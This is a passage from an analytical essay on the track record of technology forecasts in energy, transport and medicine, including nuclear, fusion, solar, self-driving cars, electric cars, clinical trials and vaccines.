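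The direction of the error therefore depends on the date of the forecast as well as the technology. Forecasters expected too much during the boom and too little after Chernobyl, as if they assumed the mood of the time would last.

More recent forecasts of nuclear capacity have again been too optimistic. *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007) gives the IAEA's low and high projections for 2030 as 447 GW and 679 GW. The low projection assumed that no new plants would be built beyond those already under construction or firmly planned. But after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan permanently closed many of its reactors and Germany closed all of its own. World capacity was 370 GW at the end of 2006 and about 377 GW at the end of 2024, so even the low projection will probably turn out too high.

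### Fusion

Fusion forecasts have been too optimistic for even longer. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, whereas today's reactors split heavy ones. In 1968 the physicist David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, which would have been by about 2003, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. In 2010 Ed Moses, then director of the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, promised "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*, but no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

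Private companies have missed dates too. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several:

- Helion predicted that it would reach scientific break-even, where a reaction releases as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel, by 2017.
- Tri Alpha, now called TAE, promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020.
- Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a prototype in five years and a commercial application within ten.

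Manheimer expects every fusion start-up to fail and picked examples to suit, so the list is no guide to how often such promises fail.

Researchers' published estimates are a fairer sample. A curve fitted to them puts the first fusion power plant about 19 years away in the early 1990s, 28 years away in the early 2000s and 18 years away in the early 2020s. The expected date therefore moved from about 2012 to about 2031 and then to about 2041, a delay of 29 years in 30 years. The expected wait has shortened only since the early 2000s.

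Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot forecasts from 1986 to 2025 and conclude that conventional magnetic fusion will not arrive in the foreseeable future. They favour rival approaches, but their strongest evidence is the fact that no device that holds its fuel with magnets has ever produced more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel. The record has stood since 1997. The National Ignition Facility passed its own version of break-even in 2022, when a fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers had delivered. That result could count as a success for a capability forecast about a laboratory reaction, but it is a long way from a power plant.

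The fusion companies Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion and TAE all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*). Helion has said it plans to supply Microsoft with power by 2028 (TechSpot, 2026, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*). But it has begun to hedge on when it will sell electricity, according to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026).

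### Solar power, wind and batteries

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them using integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy system and climate together and inform international climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 therefore cost about $20 in 2020, compared with about $77 under the average projection and at least $54 under the most optimistic one.

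The teams reported these projections in 2014, when they could already have seen several years of the decline. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and is separate from the IAEA, made the same kind of error. Way and colleagues found that even IEA and model projections that assumed strong climate policy and rapid technical progress were consistently higher than the actual cost of solar electricity. The IEA and the modellers also underestimated how much solar, wind and battery capacity the world would install. Over thirty years, the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year.

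Some of the pessimism came from limits that modellers had added. Many models used Wright's law, under which costs fall as production grows. Without limits, the law can produce a runaway result, because cheaper panels lead to more installations in the model, which make panels cheaper still. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of installation and set a floor on costs. Actual costs then repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist.

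Modellers can fairly say that they offer their results as projections of what would happen under certain assumptions, not as forecasts. But governments plan with these numbers, and none of the policy assumptions in the set produced a fall even half as fast as the real one.

Experts may also have hesitated to make forecasts that sounded absurd. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, a researcher named Gambhir says that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years. The cost of solar systems fell by almost exactly that much in that time.

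According to Way and colleagues, a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs based on a simple trend, Wright's law, was far more accurate than any IEA or model projection of the time. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. That was close to the 2020 average for large new solar plants, about 6 cents, but somewhat optimistic for household systems, whose electricity usually cost more.

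Wind experts surveyed in 2015 also predicted much smaller cost reductions than the industry achieved in the next five years. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the forecast costs for 2050 were 50% lower than before, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). *Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper from October 2025, cites recent studies that found many projections still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

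### Experts against trend models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested whether experts or trends forecast technology costs better. They used six energy technologies that had both recorded costs and expert elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys in which specialists give a range of likely values. They also forecast the same technologies' costs with four statistical models, some based on time and others on the amount installed. They then compared all the forecasts, which reached at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019.

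Each forecast gave a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost about nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges. CMCC, a research centre involved in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts seem to have been overconfident as well as pessimistic.

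But the models were pessimistic too, with middle forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as many governments adopted supportive policies at about the same time. If so, the six results are far from independent, and they may reflect one unusual decade more than the general accuracy of experts and models. The researchers warn against concluding that models are always better.

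### Errors about prices, demand and technology

EIA regularly checks its past projections for the United States, so several kinds of error can be compared. The figures below come from its *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*. The reference case is EIA's main projection, which assumes that current laws stay the same. The rows on electricity generation cover projections published since 2007, while the others go back to 1994.

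| What EIA projected | Average error, in either direction | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil price | 46% | 33% |
| Price of natural gas for power plants | 47% | 58% |
| Electricity price | 10% | 32% |
| Total energy consumption | 9% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% |
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% |
| Coal generation | 49% | 98% |
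| Nuclear generation | 4% | 63% |

Fuel prices were very hard to predict, and the errors went both ways. Errors in demand forecasts were much smaller, but most were overestimates, because EIA expected energy use to keep growing and it has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. New efficiency rules, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic all reduced energy use, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026).

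The average error was worse for solar than for coal, although the percentages are similar. A projection that is 46% too low has to nearly double to match the outcome, while one that is 49% too high is only about one and a half times the outcome. Measuring errors as a percentage of the outcome makes pessimistic forecasts look better than optimistic ones, because a projection can't be more than 100% too low.

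Nuclear generation had the smallest error in the table, although the IAEA got nuclear power wrong by a factor of ten. American nuclear capacity hardly changed in the years the table covers, so EIA's forecasters mostly had to judge which existing plants would stay open. O'Hanlon's forecasts of ships and jet engines did well for a similar reason. The 2026 review again found that nuclear generation had stayed close to projections, while wind and solar had grown faster than projected.

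The three kinds of error are hard to separate completely, because one surprise can cause several others. Around 2008, drillers learned to extract gas cheaply from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. Gas production then rose faster than EIA had projected, in some years exceeding even the scenario that assumed plentiful supply and rapid progress. Cheap gas pushed down fuel prices and drove coal plants out of business. EIA's large error about coal, a very old technology, therefore came partly from underestimating a new way to drill for gas.

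The solar error also came partly from a deliberate choice. The reference case always assumed that tax credits for wind and solar would expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times. EIA names these extensions as one reason its projections were low, along with falling costs and state rules that required more renewable power. A forecaster free to guess what Congress would do might have come closer.

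### Factory-made panels and site-built reactors

Forecasters could not have used growth alone to tell which energy technology would keep succeeding. Way and colleagues point out that nuclear power was growing in the 1970s about as fast as solar power, wind and batteries have grown recently. But solar, wind and battery costs fell by roughly 10% a year for decades, while nuclear costs rose. After inflation, fossil fuel prices are about the same as they were 140 years ago, because better drilling and mining have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits.

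Unit size is a likely reason for the difference. It takes about 2.5 million ordinary solar panels to match the rated capacity of a one-gigawatt reactor. A manufacturer can try a small change on one batch of panels and use what it learns on the next, but reactor builders may wait ten years to find out whether a new design works. Meng and colleagues' trend models also give lower costs in 2030 for technologies made of many small, repeated units than for large ones.

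One study forecast costs directly from such features, using experts' answers about how complex each part of a technology was and how much each site needed its own design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100% for solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors. This is promising, but the researchers ran the test after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

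Small technologies such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars can spread faster than large power stations, but their growth is particularly hard to project because it depends on many local conditions, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, a study from January 2025.

Solar power also suggests that steady trends alone don't explain computing's good forecasting record. Solar costs had been falling since the 1950s and the records were public, yet the official projections were poor. A trend only helps if forecasters are willing to extend it, and those in computing may have been more willing because Moore's law was famous and the industry planned around it.

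### What a hit rate for energy measures

The hit rate for energy forecasts depends heavily on whether the scoring rule penalises pessimism. Suppose five forecasts that nuclear capacity will reach some level by 2000 are as optimistic as the IAEA's, and five that solar costs will fall to some level by 2020 are as pessimistic as the modellers'. If a forecast counts as correct whenever the level was reached by the deadline, the hit rate is 50%, because only the solar forecasts pass. It drops to 0% if each figure must be within 25% of the true value. If ten forecasts of total energy demand like the EIA's were added, nearly all of them might pass this second test.

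The earlier studies that gave energy low scores counted different kinds of error. In Japan's surveys a forecast could not lose points for being too cautious, so energy's low score there must come from predicted developments that had not happened at all. Mullins also counted a forecast as a failure if the event came much earlier than predicted. Japan's surveys would have counted a forecast that cheap solar power would arrive in 2040 as correct, while Mullins would have counted it as a failure.

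## Why do transport forecasts so often miss?

Transport forecasts miss mainly because forecasters misjudge how many people will pay for a new vehicle and how long it takes to turn a working prototype into an everyday service. Engineers have often built the machines forecasters described, sometimes on schedule. In the most direct recent study, *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) found that only about a quarter of the Japanese transport forecasts they checked had come true.

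### A quarter of Japan's transport forecasts

The researchers examined 167 transport topics, from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles, in the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001, for a total of 647 observations. *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, HSE University, puts the success rate at about 25%, with aviation and rail lowest. With 167 topics, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

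That is far below the figure of about 70% that the Institute for Future Engineering found across all fields, mostly for topics from the 1997 and 2001 surveys. Much of the difference is probably due to the field, since transport had also done badly in the earlier surveys.

The scoring rules also seem to differ. The institute asked whether each technology existed when it checked. Niyazov and colleagues presumably took the forecast dates into account, which is a stricter test. They found success rates of 26.4% for the first round of answers and 23.4% for the second. Both rounds cover much the same topics, so checking only what exists today should give almost the same rate for each.

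Maibakh, one of the researchers, attributes the second round's lower accuracy to pressure to conform, a common criticism of Delphi surveys. But if both rounds had the same number of observations, the drop in accuracy amounts to only about ten observations, which is weak evidence against a second round.

Forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle stages of development, when someone first puts them to practical use or begins to improve them. Forecasts about earlier research and later expansion were much more accurate. HSE University reports that this may be because technologies in the middle stages often fail for economic reasons even though they work. Experts also struggle to predict which of several similar solutions, such as battery cars or hydrogen cars, will win. Forecasts about later stages may have scored better partly because graders were generous with topics about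 widespread use.

Cost seems to be a bigger obstacle in transport than in most fields. The Japanese panels recorded why forecast developments had not happened, and Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason overall. Cost was also a major reason in transport, energy and construction, and in some cases the most common one.

A railway line can be delayed long after its trains work, as Japan's magnetic-levitation line has been. A test train reached 603 kilometres an hour in 2015. In 2007 the railway company said it would open the line between Tokyo and Nagoya in 2025, and it later moved the date to 2027. But the governor of Shizuoka, a prefecture on the route, withheld permission for a tunnel because of its effect on a river, and in 2024 the company said the line could not open before 2034.

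### Supersonic airliners

Airliners became faster at a steady rate for decades. The DC-3 cruised at about 200 miles an hour when it entered service in 1936, and the Boeing 707 at about 570 in 1958, an increase of nearly 5% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected about 1,340 miles an hour by 1976, close to the 1,350 or so at which Concorde began carrying passengers that January.

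The same trend pointed to about 4,200 miles an hour by 2000. Instead, British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, and airliners now cruise at about the speed of the 707.

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Boeing also expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance travel, so it designed the 747 to be convertible for freight. It expected to sell about 400 of them but built 1,574.

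Concorde used roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as an early 747. Because of sonic booms, the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which left mainly ocean routes. Pan Am and TWA had already given up their options to buy Concorde that January, months before the oil crisis made fuel much more expensive.

Extra speed was also becoming less valuable. Flying 3,500 miles takes 17.5 hours at the DC-3's cruising speed of 200 miles an hour, about 6 hours at the 707's 570 and 2.6 hours at Concorde's 1,350. The 707's speed therefore saves more than 11 hours over the DC-3's, but Concorde's saves only another 3.5. Airlines could attract far more passengers by making tickets cheaper. In the United States, the price of flying a mile, adjusted for inflation, roughly halved between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Forecasters who did badly by extending the trend in speed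 might have done well with fares instead.

The technology itself has caused some of the more recent delays. The American company Boom said in 2017 that its supersonic airliner would carry passengers in 2023. Rolls-Royce stopped working with Boom in 2022, and Boom had to start developing its own engine. Its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. By then, the company was aiming to carry passengers around the end of the decade. That June, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, so noise rules may become less of an obstacle. But Boom still has to show that it can build the airliner and that airlines can run it at a profit.

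### Self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,850 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Members of the public in Phoenix, Arizona, could first hail a driverless taxi 25 years later. The researchers could take over the steering for the other 50 miles or so, but a driverless taxi has to handle stretches like those without a person.

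Companies made many dated forecasts in the 2010s, when the cars already worked well in demonstrations.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began carrying selected members of the public in 2017, with a safety driver |
| Ford, 2016 | A large fleet of driverless cars will carry paying passengers in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
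| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis will operate at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

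Brin was right on a generous reading, because he didn't rule out a safety driver or say how many people would get a ride. The other forecasts specified scale, and all were badly wrong. A 2016 forecast that some company would run a driverless taxi service by 2021 would have been correct, since Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in October 2020.

Waymo was too optimistic about scale as well. In 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day, and expected Jaguar to build them in the first two years of production. In 2025 it provided more than 14 million rides, or about 40,000 a day. It hoped to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, about a seventh of the rate it described in 2018. Baidu was running a service of similar size in China by late 2025. In late 2026 driverless taxis are an established business in some cities,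 but people still drive nearly all cars.

Much of the delay was technical, because dangerous situations are rare and varied. It is also hard to prove that a car can handle them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at RAND, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate, *r*, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to travel that far.

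Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can gather evidence about them sooner. But a single crash can stop a service. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. The companies needed to improve their technology and earn public trust, and their forecasts allowed little time for either.

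### Electric cars

Electric cars competed with petrol cars around 1900, so most modern forecasts about them concern adoption. These forecasts were often too high at first and too low later. In 1990 California required 10% of large carmakers' new cars in the state to be emission-free by 2003, but regulators later weakened the rule, and the state did not reach that share until about 2021.

The table shows how five forecasts and targets score under a simple deadline and under Fye and colleagues' window of 30% of the horizon. Except for Ghosn's forecast, the figures include plug-in hybrids.

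| Forecast or target | When it happened | By the deadline? | Within the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan, 2009: 10% of world car sales in 2020 | 2022 | No | Yes |
| President Obama, 2011: a million electric cars on American roads by 2015 | 2018 | No | No |
| OPEC, the oil producers' group, 2015: 46 million in the world in 2040 | 2024 | Yes | No, too early |
| International Energy Agency, 2016: 30 million in the world by 2025 | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
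| Chinese government, 2017: 20% of the country's sales by 2025 | 2022 | Yes | No, too early |

Testing forecasts against a deadline favors cautious ones, as it does with solar power, and testing them against a window can also miss large errors. The International Energy Agency's projection for electric cars passes both tests, even though the world had about 58 million of them by the end of 2024, nearly twice as many as the agency had projected for 2025. OPEC raised its projection for 2040 from 46 million electric cars to 266 million after one year.

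Battery costs fell faster than energy modellers had projected, which explains part of the underestimate. But carmakers everywhere could buy cheaper batteries, and the electric share of car sales still varied widely between countries. In 2024 about 89% of new cars sold in Norway were fully electric. Including plug-in hybrids, the share was nearly half in China and about 10% in the United States. Norway had for years taxed petrol cars heavily and exempted electric ones. China had subsidised both electric cars and their manufacturers, and had many cheap models on sale. Price, policy and charging points therefore mattered at least as much as the technology.

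Changes in policy can make forecasts too high. In 2025, as the United States moved to end its tax credits for electric cars, the research company BloombergNEF cut its forecast for their share of American car sales in 2030 from 48% to 27%.

Forecasters also overestimated the adoption of hydrogen cars, which need expensive fuel cells and new filling stations. In 2016 the Japanese government set a target of 40,000 hydrogen cars on the country's roads by 2020, but reached only about a tenth of that. A forecast that hydrogen cars would be on sale would have been correct, since Toyota had been selling one since 2014. Drivers could charge a battery car at home, but they needed a nearby station to refuel a hydrogen car, and companies had little reason to build stations for so few cars.

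### Capability or adoption?

Transport forecasts get both capability and adoption wrong, but they get adoption wrong more consistently. Supersonic airliners and hydrogen cars worked, but few were sold. Self-driving cars fell short on capability in the 2010s, because those that could drive well on most journeys still needed a driver. Forecasts of electric car adoption were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

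Even when the technology is familiar, forecasters struggle to predict how much people will use it. A study by Bent Flyvbjerg, who researches large projects, found that half of traffic forecasts for new roads were wrong by more than 20%, according to Planetizen's *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%*. Rail forecasts were worse, and road forecasts had not improved in 30 years. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters exaggerate a project's benefits to get it approved, and doesn't think honest mistakes can explain the results. Some error would be hard to avoid even without exaggeration. *The Prediction of Future Outcomes* points out that a port or airport can easily take five years or more to build, by which time demand may have changed, and then stay in use for decades.

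People also combine new technologies with old ones in ways that forecasters miss. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Odlyzko gives the example of railways, which many people expected to replace horses. Railways carried more goods, and horses had to haul them to and from stations, so the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Odlyzko also notes that people have predicted for about two centuries that better communications would reduce travel, but communications and travel have grown together.

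Vehicles also last a long time, so a new technology spreads slowly even after most buyers choose it. Nearly nine in ten new cars in Norway were electric in 2024, but at the end of that year electric cars made up only a little over a quarter of the cars on its roads. Someone who correctly forecast that most new Norwegian cars would be electric by 2024 would have been wrong to expect most drivers to have one by then.

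## Is medicine really hard to forecast?

Medical forecasts seem least reliable when they depend on whether a new treatment will work. Forecasts about medical tools, or about how doctors and therapists will practise, have done better in the few cases that anyone has checked. Medicine's score in a study can therefore depend on how many forecasts of each kind the study includes. This may partly explain why health did poorly on Albright's list but came near the top of Japan's surveys when partly realised topics counted as realised.

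### How few forecasts anyone has checked

Health services need to know which expensive technologies are coming, so they commission a lot of forecasts. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) searched for studies that named future health technologies and looked 3 to 20 years ahead. It found 15, of which 13 consulted experts and none extrapolated trends. A follow-up, *Past speculations of future health technologies* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2017), extracted 896 predicted topics from those studies and classified the 685 that were health technologies, which ranged from malaria vaccines to electronic prescriptions.

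Neither review measured accuracy. Doos and colleagues classified the predictions by type, purpose and disease, but left later researchers to check how many had come true. They searched for earlier studies of the accuracy of such forecasts and found only two.

One of the two, *Case studies on forecasting for innovative technologies* (Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein, 2015), examined 20 predictions made between 2007 and 2010 by the ECRI Institute, an American organisation that evaluates medical technology. The predictions covered the cost, use and spread of four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery and a replacement heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel. Fifteen of the 20 were counted as accurate because they agreed with ECRI's own revised forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so a prediction could pass even if ECRI had made the same mistake twice. All five errors concerned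 two of the technologies, and Doos and colleagues report that unusual licensing and reimbursement decisions partly caused them.

The other study, by Douw and Vondeling, tested whether oncologists could predict which new cancer drugs would matter over the next five years. The oncologists were good at recognising drugs that would have little effect on health services, but missed 37% of those that later needed official guidance. Few studies measure what forecasters overlooked, which a hit rate leaves out.

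Longer-term forecasts about mental health care have done surprisingly well. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of 18 scenarios from 1981. Forecasters had expected nine to happen within thirty years and nine not to, and 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. With so few forecasts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%.

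A similar test in cognitive rehabilitation, which helps people regain memory and thinking skills after a brain injury, gave a similar result. In 1987 Frederick Parente asked fifty licensed professionals about 31 possible changes in the field. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) found that they correctly predicted whether a change would happen about 80% of the time, and predicted when to within one to five years. Most of their mistakes were expecting changes that never came. Parente was checking his own survey, and some of the dates depended on the memories of 12 practitioners.

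These forecasters were predicting the habits of their own profession, which they could observe and even influence. Experts can still be wrong about their own field. According to *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* (2024), experts on substance use in Finland correctly predicted in 2009–2011 that drug use would keep rising. But they also expected family doctors and other primary care services to treat more people with addictions, and the system instead became more specialised. Predicting how therapists will work is also a different skill from predicting whether an untested drug will cure someone.

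Most other published predictions about medicine can't be scored. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (2018) describes nearly all of them as commentaries by one or two authors, usually with no probability or date.

### Can specialists predict the results of trials?

Clinical trials offer a much cleaner test, because researchers name in advance the main result they are looking for, and the treatment either achieves it or doesn't. Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University and several colleagues have used trials to measure how well specialists forecast.

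They use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked lead researchers about their own newly registered trials. They invited researchers from 4,443 trials, and 740 replied.

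| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main result favoured the new treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruited as many patients as planned | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The trial closed on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

When forecasting the main result of their own trials, the researchers did no better overall than someone who always said 50%. They had some idea which trials would succeed. If one trial succeeded and another failed, the researcher running the successful one had given the higher probability about three times in four. But their probabilities were too high and too extreme, which cancelled out this advantage.

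The researchers were far worse at predicting their own schedules. The 13% figure may exaggerate the delays, because 27% of trials closed on time in a larger group of 7,327 finished trials. Even so, a forecaster who knew nothing about the trials and said 27% every time would have scored 0.14, better than the researchers' 0.52.

Specialists forecasting trials they are not running have had mixed results. In one test, 137 oncologists forecast five cancer trials in their own specialties. They scored 0.29 on average, worse than always saying 50%, and could barely tell the successes from the failures. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports more skill in a larger test, with 148 experts and 25 trials. These experts scored 0.21 to 0.22, and gave a successful trial a higher probability than an unsuccessful one 70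 to 73% of the time. Practising beforehand on five finished trials made no difference. Twenty-five trials is a small sample but better evidence than five, so cancer specialists probably have a modest ability to predict which trials will succeed.

Computer models may be slightly better than experts. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) cites one that ranks an approved drug above a rejected one about 80% of the time. The model can use trial results, though, which makes its task easier than the one Kimmelman's experts faced.

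Trial results are also unusually hard to forecast, because doctors are supposed to compare two treatments in a randomised trial only if experts don't already know which is better. This rule is meant to exclude questions with obvious answers, so these scores probably understate how much specialists know about medicine in general.

### What happens to most new drugs

A forecaster can at least start from the base rate of drug approval. Companies usually test a drug in three stages: Phase I looks mainly at safety, Phase II at whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III at whether it works in a large group of patients. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculated success rates for 2014–2023 from 10,954 development programmes, each testing one drug for one disease. About 47% of programmes passed Phase I, 28% of those passed Phase II, and 55% of those passed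 Phase III. Regulators approved 92% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying these rates gives a programme entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching approval.

The success rate depends on the disease. It is 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports a rate of 9.7% for vaccines in 2011–2020, compared with 7.9% overall. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a synthesis of 25 publications, traces high failure rates back to drugs that entered trials in 1963.

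Anyone who predicts that every new drug candidate will fail will be right 93% of the time, so a low success rate doesn't by itself make drugs hard to forecast. The difficulty is in predicting which candidates will succeed. The hit rate, or share of forecasts that come true, makes medicine look harder to forecast than it is because people mostly publish forecasts that a treatment will succeed.

Forecasting that some drug will work is much safer than forecasting that a particular one will. If ten candidates for a disease enter Phase I, each with a 6.7% chance of approval, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 50% chance that at least one will be approved. With thirty candidates, the chance is about seven in eight. But the candidates often rely on the same idea about what causes the disease, so all thirty can fail if that idea is wrong.

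It is easier to set limits on when a new drug could reach the market than to predict whether it will succeed. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Anyone forecasting which new drugs will be on sale in five years can therefore ignore nearly everything that has not yet entered trials.

### Sequencing became cheap, but cures came slowly

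The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen faster than the cost of computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates it at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, under $8,000 in late 2011 and roughly $1,200 in late 2015.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 35% a year between 2001 and 2007, then much faster because laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a cost of $1.3 million in late 2011, about 170 times the actual figure, and would not have expected a $1,000 genome until 2028.

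The institute's own forecast was more accurate than the trend. In 2004 it began funding research towards a $1,000 genome, which it thought might take ten years, and costs came close to that level only about a year late. Engineers could measure their progress towards this goal. A sequencing machine only has to read DNA cheaply and accurately, and its makers can find out within days whether a change has helped.

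Forecasts of what genome sequencing would do for patients were too optimistic. In June 2000, when scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, Francis Collins, director of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. By 2020 doctors were choosing some cancer drugs according to the mutations in a patient's tumour, but the genome had changed the treatment of common conditions such as heart disease and diabetes far less. In late 2023 regulators first approved a CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. On a generous reading, the forecast was partly right. Knowing a gene's sequence may suggest a treatment, but researchers still have to test whether it works in people.

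### Why one vaccine took a year and another is still missing

The best-known forecast of an HIV vaccine was more modest than many people remember. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. American researchers began testing one in people in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped. The later forecasts and targets were for a vaccine that worked. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing one within ten years, and the predictions that Doos and colleagues collected include the first effective HIV vaccine.

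No one has yet won approval for an HIV vaccine. In the most encouraging large trial, reported from Thailand in 2009, the vaccine reduced infections by 31%, which was too little for general use. Researchers stopped a follow-up trial in South Africa in 2020 because the vaccine wasn't working, and large trials of another vaccine design failed in 2021 and 2023.

The main obstacle to an HIV vaccine is biological. HIV mutates very quickly and inserts itself into the DNA of the cells it infects. The immune system almost never clears it, so vaccine designers have no natural recovery to imitate. More money and faster trials would have let researchers discover each failure sooner but would not have made the failed vaccines work.

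Progress came from drugs instead. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 women given twice-yearly lenacapavir injections caught HIV, and US regulators approved the drug for prevention in 2025. A forecast of "an injection that protects against HIV" would therefore have come true, while a forecast of a vaccine would not. Krugman and Kay disagreed about Kahn and Wiener's home-computer forecast for much the same reason.

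Many experts were too pessimistic about how soon a COVID-19 vaccine would be available. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led infectious disease research at the US National Institutes of Health, said a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. That June, Kimmelman and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine specialists, whose average best guess was that the public would be able to get one in the autumn of 2021. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by 19 April 2021.

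Past experience suggested that a Covid-19 vaccine would take much longer. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the fastest before then, had taken about four years. But much of the usual time is spent raising money, waiting for one trial to finish before planning the next, and waiting for enough people to fall ill. In 2020 governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and companies overlapped the stages of testing. The virus was also spreading so quickly that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people had enough cases for its final analysis in less than four months. Of the 170 cases, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group.

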